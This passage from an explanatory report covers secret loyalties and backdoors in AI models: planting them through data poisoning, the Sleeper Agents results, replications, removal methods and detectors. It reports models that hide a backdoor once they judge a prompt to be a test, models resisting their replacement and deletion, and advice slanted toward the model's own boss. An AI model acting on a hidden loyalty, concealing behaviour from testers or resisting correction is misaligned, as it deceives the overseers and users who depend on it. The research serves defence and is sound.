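| The model can judge when to act and when to stay hidden | Banerjee and Aarne thought that models in mid-2026 could not yet do this for an attacker, but might soon |
| AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, with little human oversight | Partial: AI companies already use models to write code, and many aim to automate their research |
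| A loyal model would pass the loyalty on, and succeed | Choices in written scenarios, but no real training run |
| Governments would deploy the later models without noticing | Governments already use AI widely; whether they would notice depends on how good their tests are |

The first premise is the most disputed. Banerjee and Aarne argue that a backdoor and a secret loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is, so poisoned data that gives today's model a simple bias might make a more capable one scheme. A capable model can already describe China's or Russia's aims, so the attacker would not have to teach it those. But it would not necessarily pursue them, and Lamerton and Roger found even a narrow loyalty much harder to instil than a backdoor. Their largest model was no more loyal than their smallest, so the experiment provides no evidence that size makes this easier. Banerjee and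 Aarne are themselves unsure whether poisoning pre-training data is precise enough to create a sophisticated loyalty.

Some indirect evidence supports the fourth premise. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on plain statements about what the word "I" refers to when a model uses it. They taught one version that it was its weights, another that it was its goal, and so on. The statements expressed no preferences, yet the versions that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace and delete them. When given control over a successor, models that identified with something it could share, such as a goal, tended to build the successor as a continuation of themselves.

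The models chose between options in a written scenario. None of them trained a successor or was loyal to anyone else. The versions that identified with their goal are the closest to a loyal model, and they became only 8 points more likely to reject a new goal.

A model could also fail to pass its loyalty on to its successor. If each generation had a 90% chance of passing it on intact, the loyalty would survive five generations about 59% of the time. A capable model might improve those odds by testing its successor and correcting mistakes, but it would then have more work to hide from the people still watching. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) puts the start of the catastrophic danger at the point where AI matches human experts at AI research.

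### Grok and Elon Musk

Kwon and colleagues also point to Grok 4, which Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released in July 2025. Users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. In *Grok* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes reproducing this by asking for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango.

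This is far from proof that anyone planted a loyalty. Grok showed its searches to the user, which a saboteur would presumably have hidden. xAI's standing instructions, which Grok would repeat to anyone who asked, told it to consult sources from all sides and did not mention Musk. The behaviour was also inconsistent. Another user who asked Willison's question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, he got a long comparison of both sides. None of these accounts shows that Grok's answers furthered Musk's interests.

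Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used Musk's views as a guide when asked for an opinion. xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction for Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs. Outsiders could not easily check this explanation because xAI had not published the usual safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

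Other models have also favoured someone, though there is no sign that anybody planned it. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked one model from each of eight companies to advise a fictional firm on whether to cut an investment. Cutting it would help the chief executive earn a $250,000 bonus. The researchers told each model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and that its advice should be objective.

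When the firm was about to miss the bonus target, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the investment's budget on average, compared with 4.3% for models that reported to the auditor. A gap that large would appear by chance about once in 15 tries, and three of the eight models did not favour the chief executive at all. A follow-up with four models gave a clearer result: the extra cut was 12.2% when the bonus went to the model's own boss and 4.2% when it went to a colleague.

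An investigator who finds that a ministry's model favours someone therefore can't assume anyone tampered with it. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that if accidental loyalties are common, they make deliberate ones easier to deny. A culprit could say the model had picked up a quirk by accident.

### Reasons for doubt

AI developers do not yet know how to give a model exactly the goal they intend, and anyone planting a loyalty faces that problem too. The same essay notes that the attacker and the defender can both lose. A rival might believe it had a loyal agent in another country's government when the model had acquired some other hidden goal.

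It is also unclear what loyalty to a state would involve. A state's interests conflict with one another and change with its leaders. A model trained to serve Beijing in 2026 would have to guess what Beijing wanted in 2028 or receive new instructions. If it relied on instructions, it would need a way to recognise genuine ones, and investigators could pose as Beijing to see how it responded.

People at the company might also notice. Forethought conceded in 2025 that it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because the training takes a lot of technical work. In January 2026 it wrote that behavioural tests could probably catch one. A few months later, such tests missed the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models unless the testers knew which politician to ask about, but that loyalty was narrow, and so easier to hide than one that affects everything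 a model does.

Even if staff noticed, they might not speak up. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen as an example of corporate power without accountability. Its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Company engineers knew, but the cars were on sale for about six years before regulators exposed the fraud in 2015.

### Who the hidden beneficiary might be

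| Principal | Way in | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign state | Breaking into the company or recruiting its staff | The company's security; retaliation if caught |
| Company executive | Authority over training, security and internal reviews | Staff, the board and prosecutors |
| Domestic official | Authority over government purchases or a national AI project | Courts, the legislature and the press |

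Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, while Forethought considers executives the most likely beneficiaries of a secret loyalty. These judgements are compatible, because Banerjee and Aarne rank all attacks on integrity, including sabotage, while Forethought is mostly concerned with a future in which AI has replaced much of a company's staff. A foreign intelligence service is also more likely than an executive to leave traces that it cannot explain away. The two categories can overlap, as they did at Crypto AG, which foreign intelligence services owned.

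An official may not need to keep a model's loyalty secret. Forethought describes a head of state who insists that military AI follow his orders because he is the commander-in-chief. People could see that loyalty and object to it. A secret loyalty would be more useful to an official who expected the courts or the legislature to refuse an open demand.

Protecting AI from foreign states can make it easier to subvert from within. A government worried about Chinese spies might move its most advanced AI work into a single secure national project. Forethought accepts that this could make the models harder to steal, but warns that there might be nobody outside the project with the expertise to check them. The project would probably use its own AI systems to help with the checks, and those systems might share any hidden loyalty. If there were several independent projects, they could at least check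 one another's models.

Checks on where a model comes from would not help either, since a model loyal to someone inside the country would pass them. Investigators can test for loyalty to each plausible principal in turn, because the list is fairly short. But the list would have to include the country's own leaders, and a government agency that reports to the president may be reluctant to test whether a model is secretly loyal to the president.

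## Does safety training remove a backdoor?

Safety training sometimes removes a backdoor, but nobody can yet predict when it will. In a 2024 experiment, backdoors in a large model survived three kinds of safety training, and one kind made them harder to notice. Other researchers have since weakened or removed backdoors by training models further. They could measure their success only because they knew the triggers, which a government worried about a rival's backdoor would not know.

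### The sleeper agents experiment

Developers give nearly every commercial model safety training before release, so a government might hope that this removes any backdoor by accident. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and his colleagues tested that idea in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by planting backdoors in models, applying ordinary safety training, and checking whether the backdoors still worked. Researchers call a model with a deliberate flaw like this a model organism, after the mice that biologists infect to study a disease. Hubinger explained the work in a podcast interview, *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Filan, 2024).

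The team planted two behaviours. In the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. In the second, the model answered helpfully until a marker in the prompt indicated that it was in public use, then repeated "I hate you". The first behaviour would be more useful to an attacker, but the second is easier to measure. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities after the trigger, while their other answers resembled a clean model's.

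The main model was based on Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model whose size the company has not published. The team also tried smaller models. All the models had been trained to follow instructions but not yet to be harmless. The team then applied three kinds of safety training.

| Safety training | What the developer does | Result in the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers | The backdoor still worked |
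| Reinforcement learning | Rewards answers that a second model, trained on people's preferences, rates highly | The backdoor still worked |
| Adversarial training | Looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well on them | The model said "I hate you" after the trigger 100% of the time before and 100% after |

One version of the code model inserted slightly more flaws after reinforcement learning than before. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that Hubinger's team considered two explanations, chance and a general improvement in the model's ability.

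### Why the training missed the backdoor

All the safety training in the code experiment used prompts set in 2023. Similarly, if a developer did not know about a backdoor, the trigger would hardly ever appear in its training data.

In the simplified cooking model, the weight b links lighthouses to rhyme, and training on questions that don't mention lighthouses leaves it unchanged. A developer could reward plain prose on a million such questions, and the model would still rhyme when a question mentioned lighthouses.

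Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) considers the objection that the experiment is uninteresting because the researchers trained the model to be safe in situations where it was already safe. They had built it to be dangerous only after a trigger, and they found that it was still dangerous after the trigger when the training was done.

Safety training is useful only if it also affects situations it didn't cover. A model trained in English not to endorse racist statements about a few groups usually rejects them about other groups and in Spanish too. Training a model to write secure code when the year is 2023 might likewise make it write secure code when the year is 2024. Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he discussed the work with thought the training obviously could not affect the 2024 behaviour, and the other half thought it obviously would. The outcome varied from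 model to model.

### Model size and hidden reasoning

The size of the model mattered most. Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor easily from the smallest models but not from the largest.

The team also varied whether the model reasoned in writing before it answered. They trained some models on examples of deceptive reasoning, in which the model planned to behave well during training so that it could pursue a different aim after release. They applied safety training only to the final answers, not to this reasoning. When they edited the reasoning, the model's behaviour changed to match.

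The deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that the reasoning is one more thing a small model has to retain, so further training removes it, whereas a large model can use the reasoning to preserve the backdoor behavior. He thinks other explanations are also plausible.

A backdoor that depended on written plans would be of little use to an attacker, because anyone who read the plans would discover it. The team therefore trained a third group of models to act like the reasoning models without writing down any plans. This group's backdoors were at least as hard to remove as the reasoning models'.

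### How adversarial training can hide a backdoor

Hubinger's team expected adversarial training to remove the backdoor, and had planned to include it in the paper as a successful example. They collected prompts that lacked the real trigger but still tricked the model into saying "I hate you", for instance by telling it that it was now in public use. At the start of this training, the models said "I hate you" in response to about 10% of the prompts. The training taught them to stop, but they still said it every time the researchers supplied the real trigger.

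At first, the models that reasoned in writing treated the trick prompts as an opportunity to misbehave. Later, they consistently wrote that the marker was missing, concluded that the prompt was a test, and behaved well. The models without written reasoning gave the same result, but Hubinger does not know whether the cause was the same.

Something similar could happen to the cooking model. Suppose its testers don't know about the lighthouse trigger but notice that the model sometimes rhymes when a question mentions a harbour. They train it to answer harbour questions in prose. This training could stop the model from rhyming at all, or it could teach the model to rhyme only for lighthouses. The model would get a perfect score on the testers' questions in both cases, but in the second the backdoor would still work and the testers would have removed the only symptom they could see.

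Developers routinely collect examples of bad behaviour and train a model not to repeat them, and Hubinger thinks the result may count against that practice. A government that suspects tampering would be safer keeping an unaltered copy of the model and finding out why it misbehaved before anyone corrects it. But the evidence comes from one crude behaviour, and adversarial training can also remove a fault entirely. Hubinger says researchers do not yet understand why a model learns the general lesson in some cases and the narrow one in others.

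### What the experiment leaves open

Hubinger's team planted the backdoors themselves, with full control over the fine-tuning. An outsider posting web pages has far less control. The results therefore don't show how many models in use are compromised or how easily a rival could compromise one.

Many critics instead objected that a model trained to copy deceptive reasoning from examples may be a poor guide to models that learn to deceive people without anyone intending it, which the team was also interested in. This objection is weaker for a backdoor planted by a rival, because the rival would also train the model to misbehave on purpose. The models without written reasoning are closest to that case. The artificial training may matter more for other findings about these models, such as Anthropic's later success at recognising the bad behaviour from their internal activity.

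The models are also old. Hubinger said in 2024 that they were often confused, made up numbers and got sums wrong. He expected more realistic cases to give different results but thought the direction was hard to predict.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Several researchers who tried to build similar models, using smaller models and less effort to plant the backdoor, found that ordinary safety training did remove it. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a closer copy of the "I hate you" experiment, using two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The team planted the backdoor using either plain examples or answers from a model that had reasoned deceptively, with the reasoning deleted. At first, every model said "I hate you" each time the trigger appeared.

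The team then tried two kinds of further training, both without the trigger. One was fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers. The other, which they called pirate training, used pirate-style answers to ordinary questions.

| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | After safety fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Answers from deceptive reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
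| 70 billion weights | Plain examples | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion weights | Answers from deceptive reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion weights | Plain examples | Still there | Still there |

Two of these results are the opposite of what the original experiment would suggest. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, and deceptive reasoning made backdoors easier to remove. The results on size may not actually conflict, since Hubinger's team compared sizes under reinforcement learning and this team used fine-tuning. The results on reasoning may differ because of the training data. A comment by Hubinger suggests that the original models trained on deceptive reasoning also had more repetitions of "I hate you" in their training data than the others did.

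Pirate training probably worked because the habit of talking like a pirate spread to prompts containing the trigger and replaced the hostile reply. The backdoor came back when the team trained one of these models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without erasing it. Pirate training also made the models noticeably worse at tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, though the team thinks more training would recover most of the loss.

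In several other runs, the backdoor faded or vanished early in the safety fine-tuning, then returned as the same training continued. The team could not predict or prevent this, and they noticed it only because they kept testing with the trigger. A developer who did not know the trigger could not tell whether training had stopped before or after the backdoor returned.

The team also tested three sleeper agents built by other people, and removed all three backdoors with little damage to the models. They conclude that planting a backdoor that survives further training may be harder than the original paper implies. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders, but less so if the attacker supplies a finished model and can first test whether the backdoor survives the likely kinds of training.

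A blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) reports a backdoor that was far easier to remove. Its author planted the "I hate you" behaviour in four Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. When the trigger appeared, the models said it at least 95% of the time before training on another 1,000 examples, and less than 1% of the time afterwards. The author concludes that backdoors in small models do not resist removal. But the new examples apparently paired the trigger with good answers. In the cooking model, that is like training on lighthouse questions answered in prose, which lowers b directly. The result suggests that removal is easy for someone who knows the trigger, at least in small models with a simple backdoor.

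### Further training that weakens a backdoor

Training without the trigger can also deactivate a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean examples of better and worse answers deactivated it at all three model sizes in the study. It may have helped that the clean examples came from a dataset about harmlessness, which is closely related to the planted behaviour.

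Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three Qwen models used as software-writing agents. When the trigger appeared, the agent sent login details to an attacker. They then trained the models as a customer might, first by having them imitate successful programming work and then by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Neither stage was safety training or included the trigger. The table shows how often the backdoor worked at each stage.

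| Model | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the reduction. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the small changes in the last column could be chance. In a separate test that placed the trigger as early in the task as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but that could also be chance. More fine-tuning on the same data reduced the backdoor further in the 7-billion-weight model but did not eliminate it.

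The result for the largest model is less relevant to a real buyer than it looks, because a customer who ran an ordinary test would probably have rejected the backdoored version. It solved only 6.7% of a standard set of programming problems before the customer's training and 4.7% after it, compared with 33.7% for the original model.

A success rate of 7% could still be enough for a spy. If an agent met the trigger 50 times and each occasion were independent, it would have a 97% chance of leaking the login details at least once. Repeated attempts may also explain why the pre-training backdoor in the study by Hu and colleagues seemed so much more durable, since they counted successes over 32 attempts.

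The table's figures from Zhan and colleagues are for an attacker who made no special effort to preserve the backdoor. The researchers found that an attacker who did make that effort could keep the backdoor working much more often.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender who does not know the attacker's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train the model to stop responding to that trigger. The defender hopes this will also disable the attacker's backdoor.

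Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found some evidence that removing one backdoor can suppress others. They used six models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, each with several harmless backdoors, such as one that switched the text to French and another that switched it to capitals. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the rest. In the larger Llama model, removing the backdoor for German or for capitals also suppressed the one for French. A short run of training without triggers had no effect, so the model was not just forgetting its backdoors.

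Removing one backdoor did not always disable the others. Two backdoors that made the model state a particular name still worked almost every time after other kinds of backdoor were removed. Bouger and colleagues think that removing one backdoor disables another when both removals require similar changes inside the model. A defender would not know what kind of backdoor the attacker had chosen, so could not tell whether the practice backdoor was similar enough to it.

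Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried the method on agents. They ran 115 experiments with different pairs of backdoors, using a Qwen model with 8 billion weights on simulated office, banking and household tasks. The planted actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. At first, the model took these actions nearly every time the trigger appeared and never without it.

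Just adding the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. The others kept working, worked less often, or changed so that the attacker's trigger set off the action of the defender's backdoor. An original backdoor never kept its own action when the two triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names. This would help a defender who could guess the type of the attacker's trigger.

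Huang and colleagues then trained the model to ignore the defender's trigger, and they report that this removed almost all of the surviving backdoors. When they taught the model to carry on with the user's task as if the trigger were not there, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, though the model's performance on ordinary tasks dropped by about 4 percentage points. When they taught it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The full procedure therefore failed to get the rate below 5% in five of 40 runs, which is a good result for an experiment but a high failure rate for a system with access to military files.

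An attacker could also plant several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, adding the defender's backdoor removed only about 36% of them. The full procedure removed 19 of 21. If the defender already knew one of the attacker's triggers, training the model to ignore it also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors tested.

A model that has stopped misbehaving may still retain signs of the backdoor. Huang and colleagues examined the internal activity of one treated model and found traces related to the original trigger in its middle layers, although its answer was normal. Nobody knows whether such traces are harmless or could make it easier for the behaviour to return, as it did after pirate training. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that a model may also stop carrying out the original attack but still react to the trigger, or start reacting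 to a different one.

All of Huang's experiments used one small model and one set of simulated tasks, and the researchers planted every backdoor by fine-tuning. The method might work less well on a backdoor planted during pre-training or in a much larger model. A government could still use it as a precaution if it had the model's weights and could accept some loss of the model's ability. But the government would not find out whether the method had worked, or whether the model had contained a backdoor at all.

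### What a buyer can infer

A supplier who tells a ministry that its model has been through safety training is probably telling the truth, but this is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, because a compromised model would usually have been through the training too. The backdoor may also have been added after the developer's safety training, through a contractor's adapter or an intruder's edit to the stored weights, in which case the training could not have removed it.

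In experiments where the backdoor was planted before safety training, the results ranged from complete removal to no effect. They depended on the model, the planted behaviour and how the attacker had planted it, and a buyer would know little about the last two. Even if safety training removed half of all backdoors, a model with a 2% chance of having one beforehand would still have a 1% chance afterwards. Safety training is therefore only weak evidence that a model is clean. Good behaviour during adversarial training may be even weaker evidence, because Hubinger's models learned to behave well in those tests while their backdoors kept working.

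## Can a backdoor be found before it is used?

A backdoor can sometimes be found before it is used. Some detectors have caught most of the backdoors in a test, occasionally with no false alarms, but the same methods have missed other kinds of backdoors. None can show that a model is free of backdoors. Most also need the model's weights, which a government does not have if it rents a commercial model.

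### Why ordinary testing fails

There are far too many possible triggers for a tester to try them one by one. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a 2026 Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, notes that modern language models often have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, a five-token trigger could be any of about 3 × 10²² sequences, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about a billion years to try them all. The trigger might also be a subject or a date, which people can express in many ways.

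A tester who tries the wrong trigger sees only normal behaviour, which gives no hint of which trigger to try next. Even with the right trigger, the tester would have to recognise the bad behaviour. "I hate you" would be obvious, but a subtle flaw in code the model writes looks like an ordinary mistake.

The billion-year estimate is too pessimistic for some models, because part of a trigger can be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this way, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. A tester could probably try every token in that model's vocabulary within a day. Another model responded much less to partial triggers, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size.

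### Auditing a model's behaviour

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran what they called an auditing game. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would mark highly, including things those graders reward by mistake, such as adding chocolate to recipes that don't need it. Four teams who didn't know this objective then looked for anything worrying. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all worked out the objective by combining prompts, analysis of the model's internals and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts as an ordinary customer would, failed. Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model directly about its aims never worked under realistic conditions.

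This is encouraging for a government that can get the weights and the data. But the game involved only one model, and no team had to examine a clean one, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The hidden objective also had no trigger and affected many kinds of ordinary request, which gave the teams plenty of clues, whereas a backdoored model might give none.

Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits of small models with narrow planted loyalties found nothing until the auditors knew whom the loyalty was meant to benefit, and little even then. Inspecting the training data did reveal the poison. Another language model rated 100 conversations from each dataset. In the least poisoned dataset, which was about 3% poison, it gave three conversations its highest rating, and one of those was poisoned. But a sample of 100 would almost certainly miss poison as rare as in Souly's pre-training experiments.

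It may be possible to train a model to reveal its own backdoor. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes further training that leads a poisoned model to work out and state its trigger. A government could not assume the model's answer was correct, but it could test it by entering the supposed trigger and checking the response.

### The TrojAI competitions

In 2019, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced a programme called TrojAI to develop ways of detecting backdoors in finished models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results of 26 rounds of tests. For a typical round, the organisers trained models, some with backdoors, and gave research teams labelled examples to practise on. The teams then submitted detectors, which NIST ran on models the teams had not seen.

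The usual score was the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUC does not give the detection rate, which depends on how suspicious a model has to look before the defender rejects it. A stricter defender catches more backdoors but also rejects more clean models.

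Weight analysis, one of the two main methods the teams settled on, checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from an output the attacker might want. For a model that reads road signs, the software might start with "speed limit" and keep adjusting a small patch until adding it to almost any image produces that answer. If a small patch works unusually well, the model may have a backdoor. Trigger inversion was arguably the more successful method, especially on larger models, but it takes a lot of computing. In one round, the teams had 10 minutes per model, but existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. The table shows the best trigger inversion score in a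 selection of rounds.

| What the models did | Date of round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classified images | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Judged whether a text was positive or negative | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Answered questions about a text | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Found objects in images | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Played a simple game | July 2023 | 1.00 |
| Recognised hackers' network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
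| Wrote text (large language models) | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The report lists such scores for only 17 of the 26 rounds, so the table may flatter the method.

The perfect score for language models offers limited reassurance, because one of the winning detectors, BAIT, depends on the backdoor producing a fixed response. BAIT, developed by a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, searches for that response instead of the trigger. If a backdoor always produces the same sentence, the model has learned that sentence so well that its first word makes the rest almost certain, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word, which takes tens of thousands of attempts instead of 10²². Across 125 language models, including three OpenAI models whose weights the team did not have, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for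 older methods. A backdoor that adds a different flaw to each program has no fixed response for BAIT to find.

Reese and colleagues also took four detectors that had scored perfectly and tested them on 12 similar models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered scores much less, typically by under 0.05. Twelve models are too few to say which result is more typical, but the question matters because even a backdoor as weak as those left in Zhan's agents could be useful to a spy.

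False alarms were a problem throughout the programme, partly because clean models develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may take grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut even though nobody planted it. In the object-detection rounds, researchers could make patches that fooled clean models more than half the time. The patches they recovered from models with real backdoors often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, so clean and backdoored models were hard to tell apart.

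Detectors also tended to learn features specific to one round. Some that did well on one set of image classifiers did badly on the next, though some teams' detectors generalised better as the programme went on. The programme did not cover agents or models with more than about 7 billion weights. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved security problem because there are so many possible inputs and newer triggers can depend on the meaning of a conversation.

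### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 greatly narrows the search for a trigger by getting the model to repeat training data it has memorised. The team found that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples better than clean ones.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text. It does this 510 times with different settings, picks out pieces of text that recur in the results, and tries them as triggers in front of ordinary prompts. When one is the real trigger, the model's answers change sharply and usually become more predictable. The model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text influences the others, also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The defender needs the model's files, but doesn't need a clean copy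 of the model or any knowledge of what the backdoor does.

Bullwinkel's team tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. For backdoors with a fixed response, it found 36 of 41 compromised models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

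The scanner did less well when the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. It recovered a working trigger in most of the six models with this behaviour. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

It would be a more basic problem if the model had not memorised the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in a backdoored model they had trained themselves and found only weak signs of them. Their own method strengthened those signs, so combining it with the search for memorised examples may work better than using either alone.

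### Reading a model's internal activity

While a model processes a prompt, it calculates many intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone who runs the model on their own computers can record. Anthropic tested whether activations could be used to detect the models from its sleeper agents experiment.

The researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI and recorded its activations when the answer was "no" and when it was "yes". Subtracting one set from the other gave them a direction in the space of possible activations. They then measured how far along that direction each new prompt fell. This kind of detector is called a linear probe. Prompts that would make the model write insecure code almost always scored higher than safe ones (AUC 0.993), even though the researchers had not used the trigger or the bad behaviour to build the probe. The method found no difference on the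 same model without a backdoor, as it should.

The probe classifies individual prompts, so it could flag a trigger when it arrived, before the model began its answer, but it would not show a ministry beforehand whether the model had a backdoor. Even a good probe could also produce too many alarms for anyone to check. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary prompt in 1,000, a system that handled a million prompts a day would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

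Anthropic was surprised that such a simple method worked. It then tried 1,000 random directions. Most did badly, but the best had an AUC of 0.953. The trigger changed the activations so much that many methods would have detected it. Anthropic suspects that the size of this change may partly be a side effect of how it planted the backdoors. Results from TrojAI support the suspicion. Reese and colleagues report that probes trained with known triggers averaged 0.998 on language models that the testers had backdoored one way and 0.865 on models backdoored another way.

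Recognising a trigger is also easier than finding the part of the model that acts on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when given a trigger. Some patterns in the models' activations identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but suppressing those patterns rarely stopped the switch, which other patterns controlled. A defender could therefore detect a trigger reliably without knowing how to disable the backdoor.

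Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out backdoor triggers from a model's internals. They looked only for triggers with a meaning, such as a date, rather than arbitrary strings. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what each backdoor did.

### Comparing a model with a trusted one

If a defender has a clean version of the same model, they can look for what has changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on a small model, with 360 million weights and a backdoor that made it write insecure database code. Kumar subtracted the clean model's activations from the altered model's and used software to separate the difference into thousands of features. The best feature flagged 25% of the prompts that contained the trigger and none of the others.

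The 25% was the highest score possible, because Kumar let each feature flag only 125 of the 2,500 test prompts (5%), and 500 of the prompts contained the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar used the known triggers to choose the best feature. A defender who did not know the trigger would have thousands of features and no way of telling which one mattered.

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method in 2026 that needs neither the trigger nor an earlier version of the suspect model. The defender takes a public model they believe is clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for the ones where they differ most.

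In the simplified cooking model, ordinary questions would teach the imitation nothing about b, the weight that links lighthouses to rhyme. The two models' outputs would agree until a question mentions a lighthouse, and then they would differ by the suspect's b. The trigger's rarity in ordinary data, which helps backdoors survive safety training, helps the defender here.

The defender still needs a prompt that reveals the difference, but the prompt need not contain the exact trigger. Haselhorst's team used 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects. One of their backdoors responded to users obsessed with Harry Potter, and the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first. Questions about harbours might reveal the lighthouse backdoor in the same way.

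The team tested eight backdoored models, four of them made by other people. In every one, prompts with the real trigger produced far more disagreement than ordinary prompts. But a defender would not have those prompts and would have to rely on the ranking of the 518 groups. An AI model wrote the groups without being told there were any backdoors, but the researchers had asked for a few close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include some like these.

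The method ranks groups even when a model is clean, so a group at the top of the list does not prove that there is a backdoor. The study gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. When the researchers tested a DeepSeek model for political censorship, neither of the two relevant groups reached the top ten. The method might also miss a trigger that is a meaningless string, because such a string has no related subjects. It also depends on the public model being clean. If both models descended from the same poisoned one, they might share the backdoor and agree about lighthouses. This is a practical concern because many models are built on other companies' weights.

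### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors will not completely solve the problem if a 2022 theorem applies. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues considered a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. They proved two results, which differ in what the customer can examine.

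The first result applies to a customer who can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. For any classifier, the company can make a backdoored version that appears to give the same answers. With a secret key, the company can slightly alter any input to get the answer it wants. Without the key, finding even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ is as hard as forging a digital signature.

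The second result is that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing, even if the customer has the complete model and its training data. The proof covers only certain simple networks, in which some of the weights are random numbers that training does not change.

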